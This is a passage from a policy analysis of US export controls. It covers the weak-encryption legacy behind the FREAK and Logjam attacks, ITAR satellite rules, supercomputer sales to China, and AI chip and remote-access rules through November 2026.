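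US intelligence agencies did not lose all access to encrypted communications when the controls ended. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having broken a stronger form of encryption used by many private company networks. If so, the NSA had replaced some of its lost access by investing in computing power, without stopping American firms from exporting better products.

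### FREAK and Logjam: the delayed cost

Many web servers kept supporting the weak encryption of the 1990s after the rules changed, because operators wanted old software to be able to connect. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could exploit it even when the browser and the website both supported much stronger encryption.

Logjam attacks Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets a browser and a server agree on a secret key over an open connection. Each side uses a secret number and a large prime that both know to calculate a value, which it sends to the other. Both can then work out the same key, but an eavesdropper has to solve a mathematical problem that gets harder as the prime gets larger. To comply with the export rules, software designers had included a version with primes of no more than 512 bits. The length of these primes can't be compared with that of a 40-bit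 key, because an attacker can solve the problem without trying every possibility.

The attack that Adrian and colleagues demonstrated works as follows:

1. The browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods it accepts. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the list to ask for the old export version.
2. The server agrees, chooses a 512-bit prime and signs its reply to prove that it is genuine.
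3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The signature covers the prime but not the name of the method, so the browser accepts the weak prime without noticing the change.
4. The attacker solves the mathematical problem, calculates the key and forges the final message that should have revealed the tampering. After that, the attacker can read or alter everything the two sides send.

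The last step was practical because many servers used the same primes, and two primes covered 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites. The researchers needed a week of computing to prepare for each prime, and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Some browsers would normally give up sooner, but the researchers found ways to keep certain connections open or to reuse work from an earlier one.

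About 8.4 per cent of the secure websites among the million most popular domains, or roughly 45,000 sites, were vulnerable. Adrian and colleagues proved that the attack was possible, but did not show that criminals or spies had used it.

The security blogger Bassill noted that FREAK, which became public in March 2015, did much the same to RSA, another method of exchanging keys. The attacker made the server offer an export-grade key. A programming error let some browsers accept this key, although they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the 512-bit number in the key to recover the secret that protected the connection. Logjam did not need a browser error because it exploited a weakness in the protocol's design.

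The export rules only partly caused these flaws. The weak versions existed because of the rules, but protocol designers failed to protect the choice of encryption method from tampering, and server operators left obsolete options switched on for fifteen years. Bhargavan, one of the Logjam researchers, concluded that obsolete cryptography can still cause harm decades later.

The policy was meant to protect American security, but it also weakened it, because American websites and their users were among those at risk. Foreign sites had the same flaws, and American agencies could have exploited them as easily as anyone else, so it is unclear whether the flaws hurt the United States more than its rivals. After the researchers announced Logjam, the major browsers began to reject such short primes.

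## US restrictions on commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

Both civilians and armed forces use commercial communications satellites, and the rockets that launch them share much of their technology with ballistic missiles. In March 1999, Congress moved these satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use rules to the State Department's stricter arms export rules (ITAR), where they stayed until 2014. American manufacturers lost a large part of the world market over the next few years and blamed the law. But their share had recovered by 2013, while the stricter rules still applied, so market share may be a poor measure of the control's effect.

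### Two failed launches

In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch nine American satellites over six years. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress banned such launches unless the President granted a waiver, which presidents did at least seven times (Mahon 2008, *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations*). Meanwhile, President George H. W. Bush moved licensing of the less advanced communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1992, and President Clinton moved the rest in March 1996.

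Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in 1995 and 1996. The second failure destroyed Intelsat 708, built by the American company Loral, and an insurer wanted a report on the cause before it would cover more launches. The Chinese launch company invited engineers from Loral, Hughes and several European firms to review its analysis. No US officials took part. According to the Cox Report, the product of a congressional inquiry, quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the engineers disputed the Chinese findings, pointed to two other possible faults and recommended more tests. The Defense Department thought this had very likely led China to the true cause. Loral, Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which had bought Hughes, later agreed to pay fines totalling $65 million.

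The violations mainly concerned the rockets, not the satellites. Hoffner (2020) points out that the Commerce licence for the satellite did not cover rocket data, in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Congress could therefore have punished the companies without changing the satellite rules. But the State Department also complained that Commerce had approved an exchange of data without the required review by other departments, which gave Congress some reason to distrust Commerce's supervision. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999, Congress returned commercial communications satellites and all related equipment to the munitions list.

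### What the law changed for a foreign buyer

Under the Commerce rules, a company with a licence for a satellite could exchange information about it with the customer without further licences. Under ITAR it needed approval at almost every stage of a sale. The Air Force study and The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* describe the main ones:

- Before discussing technical details with a customer, the maker needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department. The average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.
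- For many overseas meetings, it had to request a Defense Department monitor 45 days ahead. One large company said that monitoring could add more than $300,000 to its costs, enough to lose a contract.
- Most satellite insurers were in London, so arranging insurance also needed approval.
- The government had to notify Congress of large contracts, which added at least two months. Some customers refused to sign until Congress had cleared the sale, but the government would not notify Congress without a contract.
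- The maker needed further permission to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site and to talk to the people who would operate it.

The State Department refused only about 1 per cent of applications between 2003 and 2006, so buyers usually got their satellite. Delay and uncertainty put buyers off more than the risk of refusal did. Intelsat, a satellite operator based in the United States, said in about 2000 that it was willing to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because American makers had trouble giving it basic information.

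European manufacturers also needed American permission to launch a satellite with even one listed American component on a Chinese rocket, although Chinese launch bids could be up to 40 per cent below Western ones. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space had a policy of building "ITAR-free" satellites without such components. It launched the first on a Chinese rocket in April 2005 and won two large contracts from China that year, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009). British makers of propulsion equipment advertised with the same label. American companies reported that the European Space Agency was paying European firms to develop substitutes for American parts.

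### What American companies reported losing

The Air Force study used a compulsory survey that the Commerce Department sent to 274 space companies and business units in 2007. The 202 that replied reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of the ITAR process between 2003 and 2006, or about $588 million a year. That was about 1 per cent of their total space sales but, by Hoffner's calculation, 17 per cent of their foreign sales. As with encryption, the companies had an interest in blaming the rules and may have overstated their losses, but the figure also leaves out contracts they never bid for.

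The paperwork was hardest on small firms. In 2006 compliance cost prime contractors 1.1 per cent of their foreign sales and makers of simpler parts and materials 7.7 per cent. About a quarter of these smaller suppliers had considered selling only at home. One was leaving the space business because it was unprofitable and because some foreign customers refused equipment that needed an ITAR licence. *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2008) describes another CSIS report, which found that smaller suppliers suffered most because exports helped to pay for their research.

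These costs were small compared with the firms' domestic business. The smallest suppliers exported only about $123 million of the roughly $1.9 billion in space products they sold in 2006, so compliance cost them about half a per cent of their total sales. Across all the firms surveyed, research spending grew by 23 per cent between 2003 and 2006, and employment grew by 22 per cent. The rules may still have damaged particular technologies. American firms had introduced no new satellite platform since 1999, while European firms had introduced three in five years. But European governments invested directly in their commercial manufacturers, so the rules may not explain the difference.

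A second survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), covered 2009 to 2012. Of its 3,780 respondents, 995 had exported space products or services under the controls. About a third of these exporters reported lost sales, totalling between $988 million and $2 billion. That is about $250–500 million a year, less than in the first survey even though far more organisations replied. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not prove that losses had shrunk. Most of the firms that reported losses lost less than $2 million over the four years, but two reported losses above $100 million each.

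Of all the respondents, 336 said they had avoided exporting items subject to ITAR, and 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors. One firm told the bureau that customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice". Some of the lost business came from confusion about the rules. One company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian manufacturer of satellite products because it could not work out whether the rules covered the magnets, even though the customer said they did not.

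### Why the published market shares differ

Critics of the law relied heavily on the decline in the American share of the satellite market. Several figures were in circulation:

| What the share measures | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
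| Same, geostationary satellites only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing (The Space Review) | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| Global market (industry study) | 75% | 45% (2000) |

The first three rows come from the Air Force study. For the first row, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives 41 per cent instead of 42 because its figures stop at 2005. The Satellite Industry Association and a research firm produced the industry study in the last row, and a California state agency paid for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* (2001).

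The American share fell by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the measure. In the late 1990s, American firms built most of the small satellites for low-orbit telephone networks such as Iridium, which launched 88 of them between 1997 and 1999. Counting each of these the same as a geostationary satellite, which is large and expensive and stays above the same point on the equator, made the earlier American share look very high. Leaving out these small satellites cuts the fall in the American share of satellites launched almost in half, from 19 points to 10.

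The reported lost sales also explain only part of the decline in revenue. If American firms had kept 63 per cent of the market, they would have earned about $2.2 billion a year more from building satellites in 2002–2006. The losses they blamed on ITAR came to roughly a quarter of this, even if every lost sale was a satellite. They also lost revenue from contracts they did not bid for, which The Space Review put at three to six outside China since 1999, based on conversations with satellite executives.

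### The case against blaming ITAR

The most important of Hoffner's five arguments against the standard account is that the American share recovered while ITAR still applied. Using Satellite Industry Association figures, he reports that it was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, higher than before the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless repeated the old comparison in 2014. The recovery is strong evidence against a permanent loss of the market, though Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher still without ITAR. However, the association's earlier revenue figures include government satellites. If the later ones do too, a few expensive American military satellites could have raised the share without any extra sales abroad.

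Hoffner also objects to the years that critics chose for comparison. Manufacturers record revenue when a satellite is launched, often two or three years after the customer orders it, so he argues that many satellites in the figures for 1996–1998 were ordered in the early 1990s, under ITAR. That is only partly right, since Commerce had taken over the licensing of some satellites in 1992. The delay is a bigger problem for the critics because customers must have ordered nearly all the satellites launched in 2000 before the law took effect. By that year the American share of revenue had already fallen from 63 per cent to 52, so about half of the decline came too early for lost orders under the new law to explain it, although licensing delays may have pushed some launches into later years.

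Hoffner also blames the collapse of the telecommunications boom. The low-orbit networks Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large one. The slump hurt American manufacturers more than European ones because the Americans had built most of these satellites. The smaller decline for geostationary satellites supports this explanation, but 10 points remain unexplained.

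The fourth argument concerns the "ITAR-free" satellites themselves. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, sold its Spacebus 4000 as ITAR-free. After a State Department investigation, the company admitted that the label was inaccurate, because some of the American parts had been subject to ITAR all along. According to SpaceNews, it said its American suppliers had wrongly described those parts as dual-use items. Aeroflex, one of those suppliers, settled with the State Department in August 2013. By then Thales had given up its ITAR-free line, and Hoffner writes that almost no such satellites were on sale when the law changed in 2014.

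This weakens the claim that Europe could do without American technology. American firms may still have lost customers, because buyers who believed the label bought French satellites. The control also failed to stop some listed American parts from going abroad without the required licence.

Finally, Hoffner argues that Europe and China would have expanded their space industries anyway, for security, jobs and technological benefits to the rest of the economy. Europe invested less in the 1980s, when ITAR also applied, so the rules alone cannot explain its later investment. The French government's part-ownership of Alcatel is another reason to expect growth even without the American rules. But a general wish for a space industry does not explain why particular customers changed supplier. The Space Review reports that Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003 instead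 of from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that American rules would delay delivery. The Canadian operator Telesat also chose Astrium after tiring of the American approval process.

Orders are a better guide than revenue because they show customers' decisions when they are made. In a 2001 industry study, annual orders for geostationary satellites fell from 16 to 13 for Californian makers between 1998 and 2000, and rose from 6 to 16 for European makers. The shift began before the worst of the telecommunications slump, which fits the claim that the law drove buyers away. But comparing two years proves little when so few satellites are sold, and the State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. American firms probably lost some orders because of the law, but the evidence does not show that it caused a lasting fall in the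 country's market share.

### The reform of 2014

Congress let the President revise the satellite rules in early 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Close allies could then buy many items without a licence. The United States kept its policy of denying sales to China, even for American parts inside a foreign satellite. The change therefore did not help buyers who had wanted an ITAR-free satellite so that they could use a cheap Chinese rocket.

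The 1999 law had both denied satellites to China and closely supervised sales to allies, and the reform separated these two policies. Allied countries had bought 73 per cent of American space exports, and the State Department had refused well under 1 per cent of licences for sales to them. As with the Cold War controls on trade among Western countries, much of the cost came from checking sales the government had little wish to stop.

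### What the law did to China's space programme

Both surveys covered the effect on American companies but not on China. The law stopped Chinese operators from buying American satellites, but by 2006 they had ordered more than six from European and Israeli makers. China could therefore still obtain modern communications satellites, though from fewer suppliers. US officials investigated whether Spacebus 4000 satellites sold to China contained controlled American technology, according to the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *French defense contractor flouting export rules*.

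China's launch business had more to lose. It had carried out 7 of the 21 launches for Iridium's first network, but after US law changed it had to look for smaller customers in Asia, Africa and South America. It still launched 15 commercial satellites between 2002 and early 2009. The European operator Eutelsat then booked a Chinese launch for a satellite without American parts.

China was also building its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Space Review writes that such buyers feared American export policy, so the law may have helped China to find customers. There is less evidence that the law caused China to develop its satellites. China launched the first test satellite for its navigation system, BeiDou, in 2000, so soon after the law changed that work on it must have begun earlier. Since then, China has extended BeiDou to the whole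 world, landed a probe on the far side of the Moon and built a crewed space station. American restrictions did not prevent any of this, but China might have done it sooner with American components and advice.

The strongest argument for the law is that it made another exchange like the one in 1996 less likely, because American satellites largely stopped flying on Chinese rockets. It is unclear how much China would have gained from more such advice. The Defense Department believed that the engineers had helped China find the fault in its rocket. According to the Los Angeles Times, later reports concluded that the information had not significantly aided China's nuclear weapons.

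In 2020 Hoffner was still recommending research into how much the rules had slowed China's progress. Such a study could look at which American components Chinese satellite makers wanted, how long they took to replace them, and how often they bought equivalents from European suppliers in the meantime.

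## Supercomputer exports to China, 1996 to 2021

A supercomputer performs far more calculations per second than an ordinary computer, usually by dividing the work among thousands of processors. Scientists use supercomputers to forecast the weather and design drugs, and weapons laboratories use them to simulate nuclear explosions. After CoCom ended in 1994, the United States still required a licence to sell China any computer above a certain speed, but it repeatedly had to raise the limit. In 2015 it also began to restrict sales to named Chinese supercomputing centres. Sixteen months later, a Chinese machine with Chinese-designed processors became the fastest in the world. Those processors came from a programme that was already under way before the restriction, so the machine does not show that the restriction backfired.

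### Why the speed limits kept rising

US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing. China was in the third tier with Russia, India and Israel. Until 2000, military buyers in this tier faced a lower limit than civilian ones. The table combines figures from GAO and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress.

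| Date | Speed above which a sale to China needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (civilian buyers), 2,000 (military) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian), 6,500 (military) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100 MTOPS chip was due that autumn. A computer with four of the new chips would reach about 24,000, above the existing limit of 20,000, so the administration raised it to 28,000. By 2001 even the slowest new desktop computers ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, the speed at which a sale to the Chinese military had needed a licence five years earlier.

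Officials based these limits more on the market than on the needs of weapons designers. In 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees American nuclear weapons work, concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers. By then China could buy much faster machines without a licence. Simulating a nuclear explosion well also requires data from real tests, which China had carried out. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS because of the market and what they thought they could control. Computers up to that speed met 98 per cent of the department's own military computing needs.

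Enforcement was weak too. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. The institute later returned it. China allowed no American checks on exported computers until 1998. In January 2002 about 700 checks were still outstanding, though some were for machines that were by then too slow to need a licence.

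### Linking many small machines into a large one

A buyer could get round the limits by linking uncontrolled computers into a cluster. In December 2000 GAO reported that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One research centre in India, a country in the same tier as China, already had a cluster. GAO called the control system "ineffective" because it rated machines one at a time. MTOPS was also a poor measure of single machines, because it depended mainly on processor clock speed and ignored how quickly data reached the processor.

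However, clusters were harder to run than to build. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that operators without a manufacturer's software had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between computers, disks and archives by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful computer. The State Department disagreed and thought clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control. On this evidence, China could probably assemble the raw speed it wanted, but the export limits made its machines slower and more laborious to use, and nobody estimated by how much.

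When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO objected that computers of that speed were not yet widely available. The administration had predicted that ten manufacturers would soon sell them, but only one, the American company Unisys, was making computers of about that speed. American industry had little to lose from a lower limit. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences to sell computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS to restricted countries. The Commerce Department approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept their limit at 28,000, so American exporters faced looser rules than their foreign competitors, whereas during the Cold War they had usually faced stricter ones.

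In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", according to its *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The new measure was a weighted count of trillions of calculations per second, and a forerunner of the one in today's AI chip rules. Like MTOPS, it measured speed. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) pointed out that the government still had not fully assessed how the faster machines could help foreign armed forces.

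### The 2015 restriction and Tianhe-2

China's National University of Defense Technology used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. In February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the university to its Entity List, along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) cited a belief that both machines contributed to "nuclear explosive activities", but published no evidence.

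The four organisations now needed a licence for anything covered by the Commerce Department's rules. BIS said it would judge each application separately, a milder policy than its usual presumption of refusal. In practice, Intel could not supply the newer processors that NUDT needed to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) gave its speed as 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations per second, almost three times that of Tianhe-2. Its processors were designed and built in China.

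The 2015 restriction cannot have caused China to develop these processors. An earlier Sunway computer, BlueLight, was running on 16-core Chinese processors in 2011, so the chip programme must have begun by then. Sixteen months was also very little time to design a new processor, make more than 40,000 of them and install them in a working machine. The restriction did not apply to the people who built TaihuLight, who belonged to a separate research centre. The machine was in Wuxi, whose supercomputing centre BIS did not list until 2021.

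The restriction may have encouraged the Chinese government to spend more on developing its own processors. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist and one of the ranking's editors, summed up China's response in slides from September 2016 as "Anything but from the US". According to Dongarra (2016), NUDT planned to finish the Tianhe-2 upgrade with Chinese processors in 2017, and China's five-year plan called for a much faster computer with no American chips. But the government had already paid for Chinese processors for years, and might have chosen this course without the restriction.

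### How good a replacement TaihuLight was

TOP500 ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a test in which they solve a very large set of equations. The test suits machines with fast processors and slow memory, because a processor can do many calculations with each number it fetches. TaihuLight was an extreme example. According to Rupp (2016), each quarter of its processor could do 765 billion calculations per second, but its memory connection carried only 34 billion bytes per second. Numbers in this kind of work take up eight bytes each, so to stay fully busy the processor had to do about 180 calculations with each number it fetched. Many scientific programs do far fewer, so the processor would have had to wait for data when running them.

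TaihuLight was also short of memory capacity. Each processor had 32 gigabytes for its 260 cores, or about 120 megabytes per core. The whole machine had 1.3 million gigabytes, roughly as much as Tianhe-2, although TaihuLight's peak speed was more than twice as high.

Software was another disadvantage for TaihuLight. Tianhe-2 used Intel's Xeon processors, for which scientists around the world already wrote programs. TaihuLight had an unfamiliar processor and its own version of Linux, according to CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips*. Researchers had to adapt their programs to use it well. TaihuLight showed that China could design a competitive processor, but it was an imperfect substitute for the upgraded Tianhe-2, especially for people with programs already written for Intel chips.

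### The listings of 2019 and 2021

In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to other builders of Chinese supercomputers. It listed the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which had developed TaihuLight's processors, and the computer maker Sugon with three related companies. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) described Sugon, the institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to reach one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops. It said that the Chinese army owned the institute and that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers.

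In April 2021 BIS added seven more organisations to the Entity List, including the supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen and the chip designers Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. In *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), the US Department of Commerce accused them of supporting China's military modernisation. The rule was stricter than in 2015 because BIS would refuse licences by default.

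By then China had probably already reached an exaflop. *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), an article in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, reports that Sunway OceanLight did so in March 2021, and that it and another Chinese machine, Tianhe-3, were the first computers in the world to pass that mark. It puts both at about 1.3 exaflops. Neither entered the TOP500. OceanLight's figure comes from a prize competition entry, so it has some support but is not an official ranking result. The article calls the TOP500 a propaganda organisation, but it also quotes Dongarra as saying that it was well known that China had these machines and had been running them for some time.

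If the date is right, the 2021 listing came too late to delay China's first exascale computer. The 2019 listing may have had more effect. Both reported machines came from the groups that had turned to Chinese processors by 2016. Dongarra's slides tentatively linked the third project, Sugon's, to the American chipmaker AMD. Sugon may have fallen behind because the 2019 listing cut it off from American technology, though the absence of one machine is weak evidence and the project could have had other problems.

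### China's return to the ranking

In June 2026 China entered LineShine, a new machine at the Shenzhen centre that BIS had listed five years earlier, in the TOP500 ranking. It took first place and kept it in November. According to Shenzhen Government Online (2026), its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs both that centre and the Guangzhou centre, which BIS listed in 2015. The table compares LineShine with El Capitan, the fastest American machine in the ranking, using figures from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

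| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack (exaflops) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPCG, a test closer to many scientific programs (petaflops) | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| Mixed-precision test, partly in less exact arithmetic (exaflops) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Energy efficiency (billion calculations per second per watt) | 52.07 | 60.94 |

LineShine doesn't seem to share TaihuLight's main weakness. It leads on HPCG, which depends heavily on how fast data moves between memory and processor, and its processors have high-bandwidth memory in the same package. But it uses about 17 per cent more electricity than El Capitan for the same work. It also falls far behind in lower-precision arithmetic because it lacks the specialised chips that speed up such calculations and that most AI work relies on.

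The Shenzhen centre told the public that LineShine had overcome "foreign technology restrictions" (Liu, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*). The centre has an obvious interest in saying so, and LineShine is not free of foreign technology. Its processors, thought to be Huawei's, use an instruction set from the British company Arm (Maruccia, 2026, *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*). The machine is good evidence that the listings did not keep China out of the top tier of scientific computing, but it does not show that China would have progressed more slowly without them.

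### What the restrictions delayed, hastened and hid

The clearest delay was to Tianhe-2. In September 2016 its owners still expected to wait until 2017 for the upgrade, so the restriction probably delayed it by one to two years, assuming that Intel's chips would have arrived in 2015 or 2016. China kept the lead because TaihuLight overtook Tianhe-2 during the wait. China may still have lost some military benefit if its weapons designers depended on programs written for Intel processors. The United States has not published an estimate of any such loss, although nuclear weapons work was its stated reason for the restriction.

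NUDT's programme is also the one that the restriction is most likely to have hastened. NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American processors, and after 2015 it planned to use Chinese ones. The restriction could at most have added money or urgency to the Sunway group's work, which was already in progress. Intel lost the Tianhe-2 order, but the greater harm to American chipmakers was that Chinese centres had less reason to design future machines around American products.

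The restrictions also seem to have made China's progress harder to observe. In November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 ranked computers and the United States had 117. By November 2026 China had 18 and the United States 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). China's count fell mostly because it chose to stop submitting new machines while its old ones dropped off the list. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* says that China had submitted no new result since 2019, while Maruccia dates its absence to 2023.

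Elektroniktidningen blames the American listings for China's silence about its supercomputers, because record-breaking machines had drawn attention to their suppliers, which Washington then listed. This is plausible but hard to prove, since worsening relations might have made China more secretive even without the listings. When China did submit LineShine, the industry analyst Addison Snell thought Beijing wanted recognition for its chip designers (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Anyone who relied on the ranking between TaihuLight and LineShine would have concluded that the United States had pulled far ahead, and might have credited export controls for a lead that probably did not exist in 2021.

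## AI chip controls and China's access to computing power, 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, the United States restricted Chinese supercomputing mainly by requiring licences to supply American parts to specific centres and companies. In October 2022, it began restricting sales of the chips used to train and run AI models to any buyer in China. Four years later, Chinese companies have far less computing power, or compute, than American ones, but their best AI models are only about half a year behind. This is partly because Chinese companies still get much of their compute from American chips, which they rent abroad or buy from smugglers.

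### The rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of chips above set limits on arithmetic speed and data links |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and stops Chinese firms from ordering through overseas affiliates |
| December 2024 | It extends its control over foreign-made products for advanced computing and chip-making |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits |
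| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | It agrees to consider licences for the much faster H200, but China in effect blocks imports |
| November 2026 | It requires a licence for supplying data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms |

The 2022 rule also covered computers and chip-making equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The December 2024 changes came in the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

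Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, twice redesigned its products to fit the limits. The first rule allowed chips with slower links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the chips in China as the A800 and H800. When BIS restricted those in October 2023, Nvidia made the H20. It had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, which made it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. These details come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. By its figures, chips designed to fit the rules, including one from Nvidia's rival AMD, supplied about 86 per cent of the foreign AI compute that China had bought legally since 2020.

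The H20 ban of 2025 shows how quickly smuggling can replace lost sales. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts this to the computing power of about 44,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In the fifteen months or so before the ban, China had bought H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly 44,000 every three months. The smuggled chips therefore about matched the lost H20 sales in arithmetic speed, though some of that smuggling would have happened without the ban.

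In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell H200 chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limited a chip's sales to China and Macau to half its sales to customers in the United States, and required Chinese buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales, states that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

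*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The calculation compares single chips and treats the H200 as uncontrolled, although buyers still needed a licence. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology noted that Congress was meanwhile considering limits on renting advanced chips through the cloud, and thought the two moves sent mixed signals about Washington's aims.

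Few of the H200s seem to have entered mainland China. Beijing in effect blocked them to make Chinese firms buy local chips, and many are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, according to a December analysis in the Hindustan Times. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received official exemptions from China's restrictions during 2026. China's shortage of legally imported chips since January has therefore been partly its own government's choice, and not solely the result of American controls.

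### The remote access rule of November 2026

After the 2023 rule stopped them from ordering chips through affiliates, many Chinese companies began renting compute from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. This remote access lets engineers in Beijing, for example, use chips in Malaysia over the internet. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

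Since 19 November 2026, an interim final rule has required a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its AI chips are going to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) (National Law Review, 2026). The rule also applies to companies from Macau and other countries on the same American restricted list, and to access through an intermediary. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.

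TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

**989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips**

Nvidia's newer B200 is about two and a half times as fast, so about 300 would reach the limit. Either number is tiny compared with the clusters that train leading models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinded, would have allowed small orders of more than twice that size without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

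The rule applies to chips that suppliers have already delivered. If a data centre starts renting to a Chinese company after buying its chips for another purpose, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. They are exempt if the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

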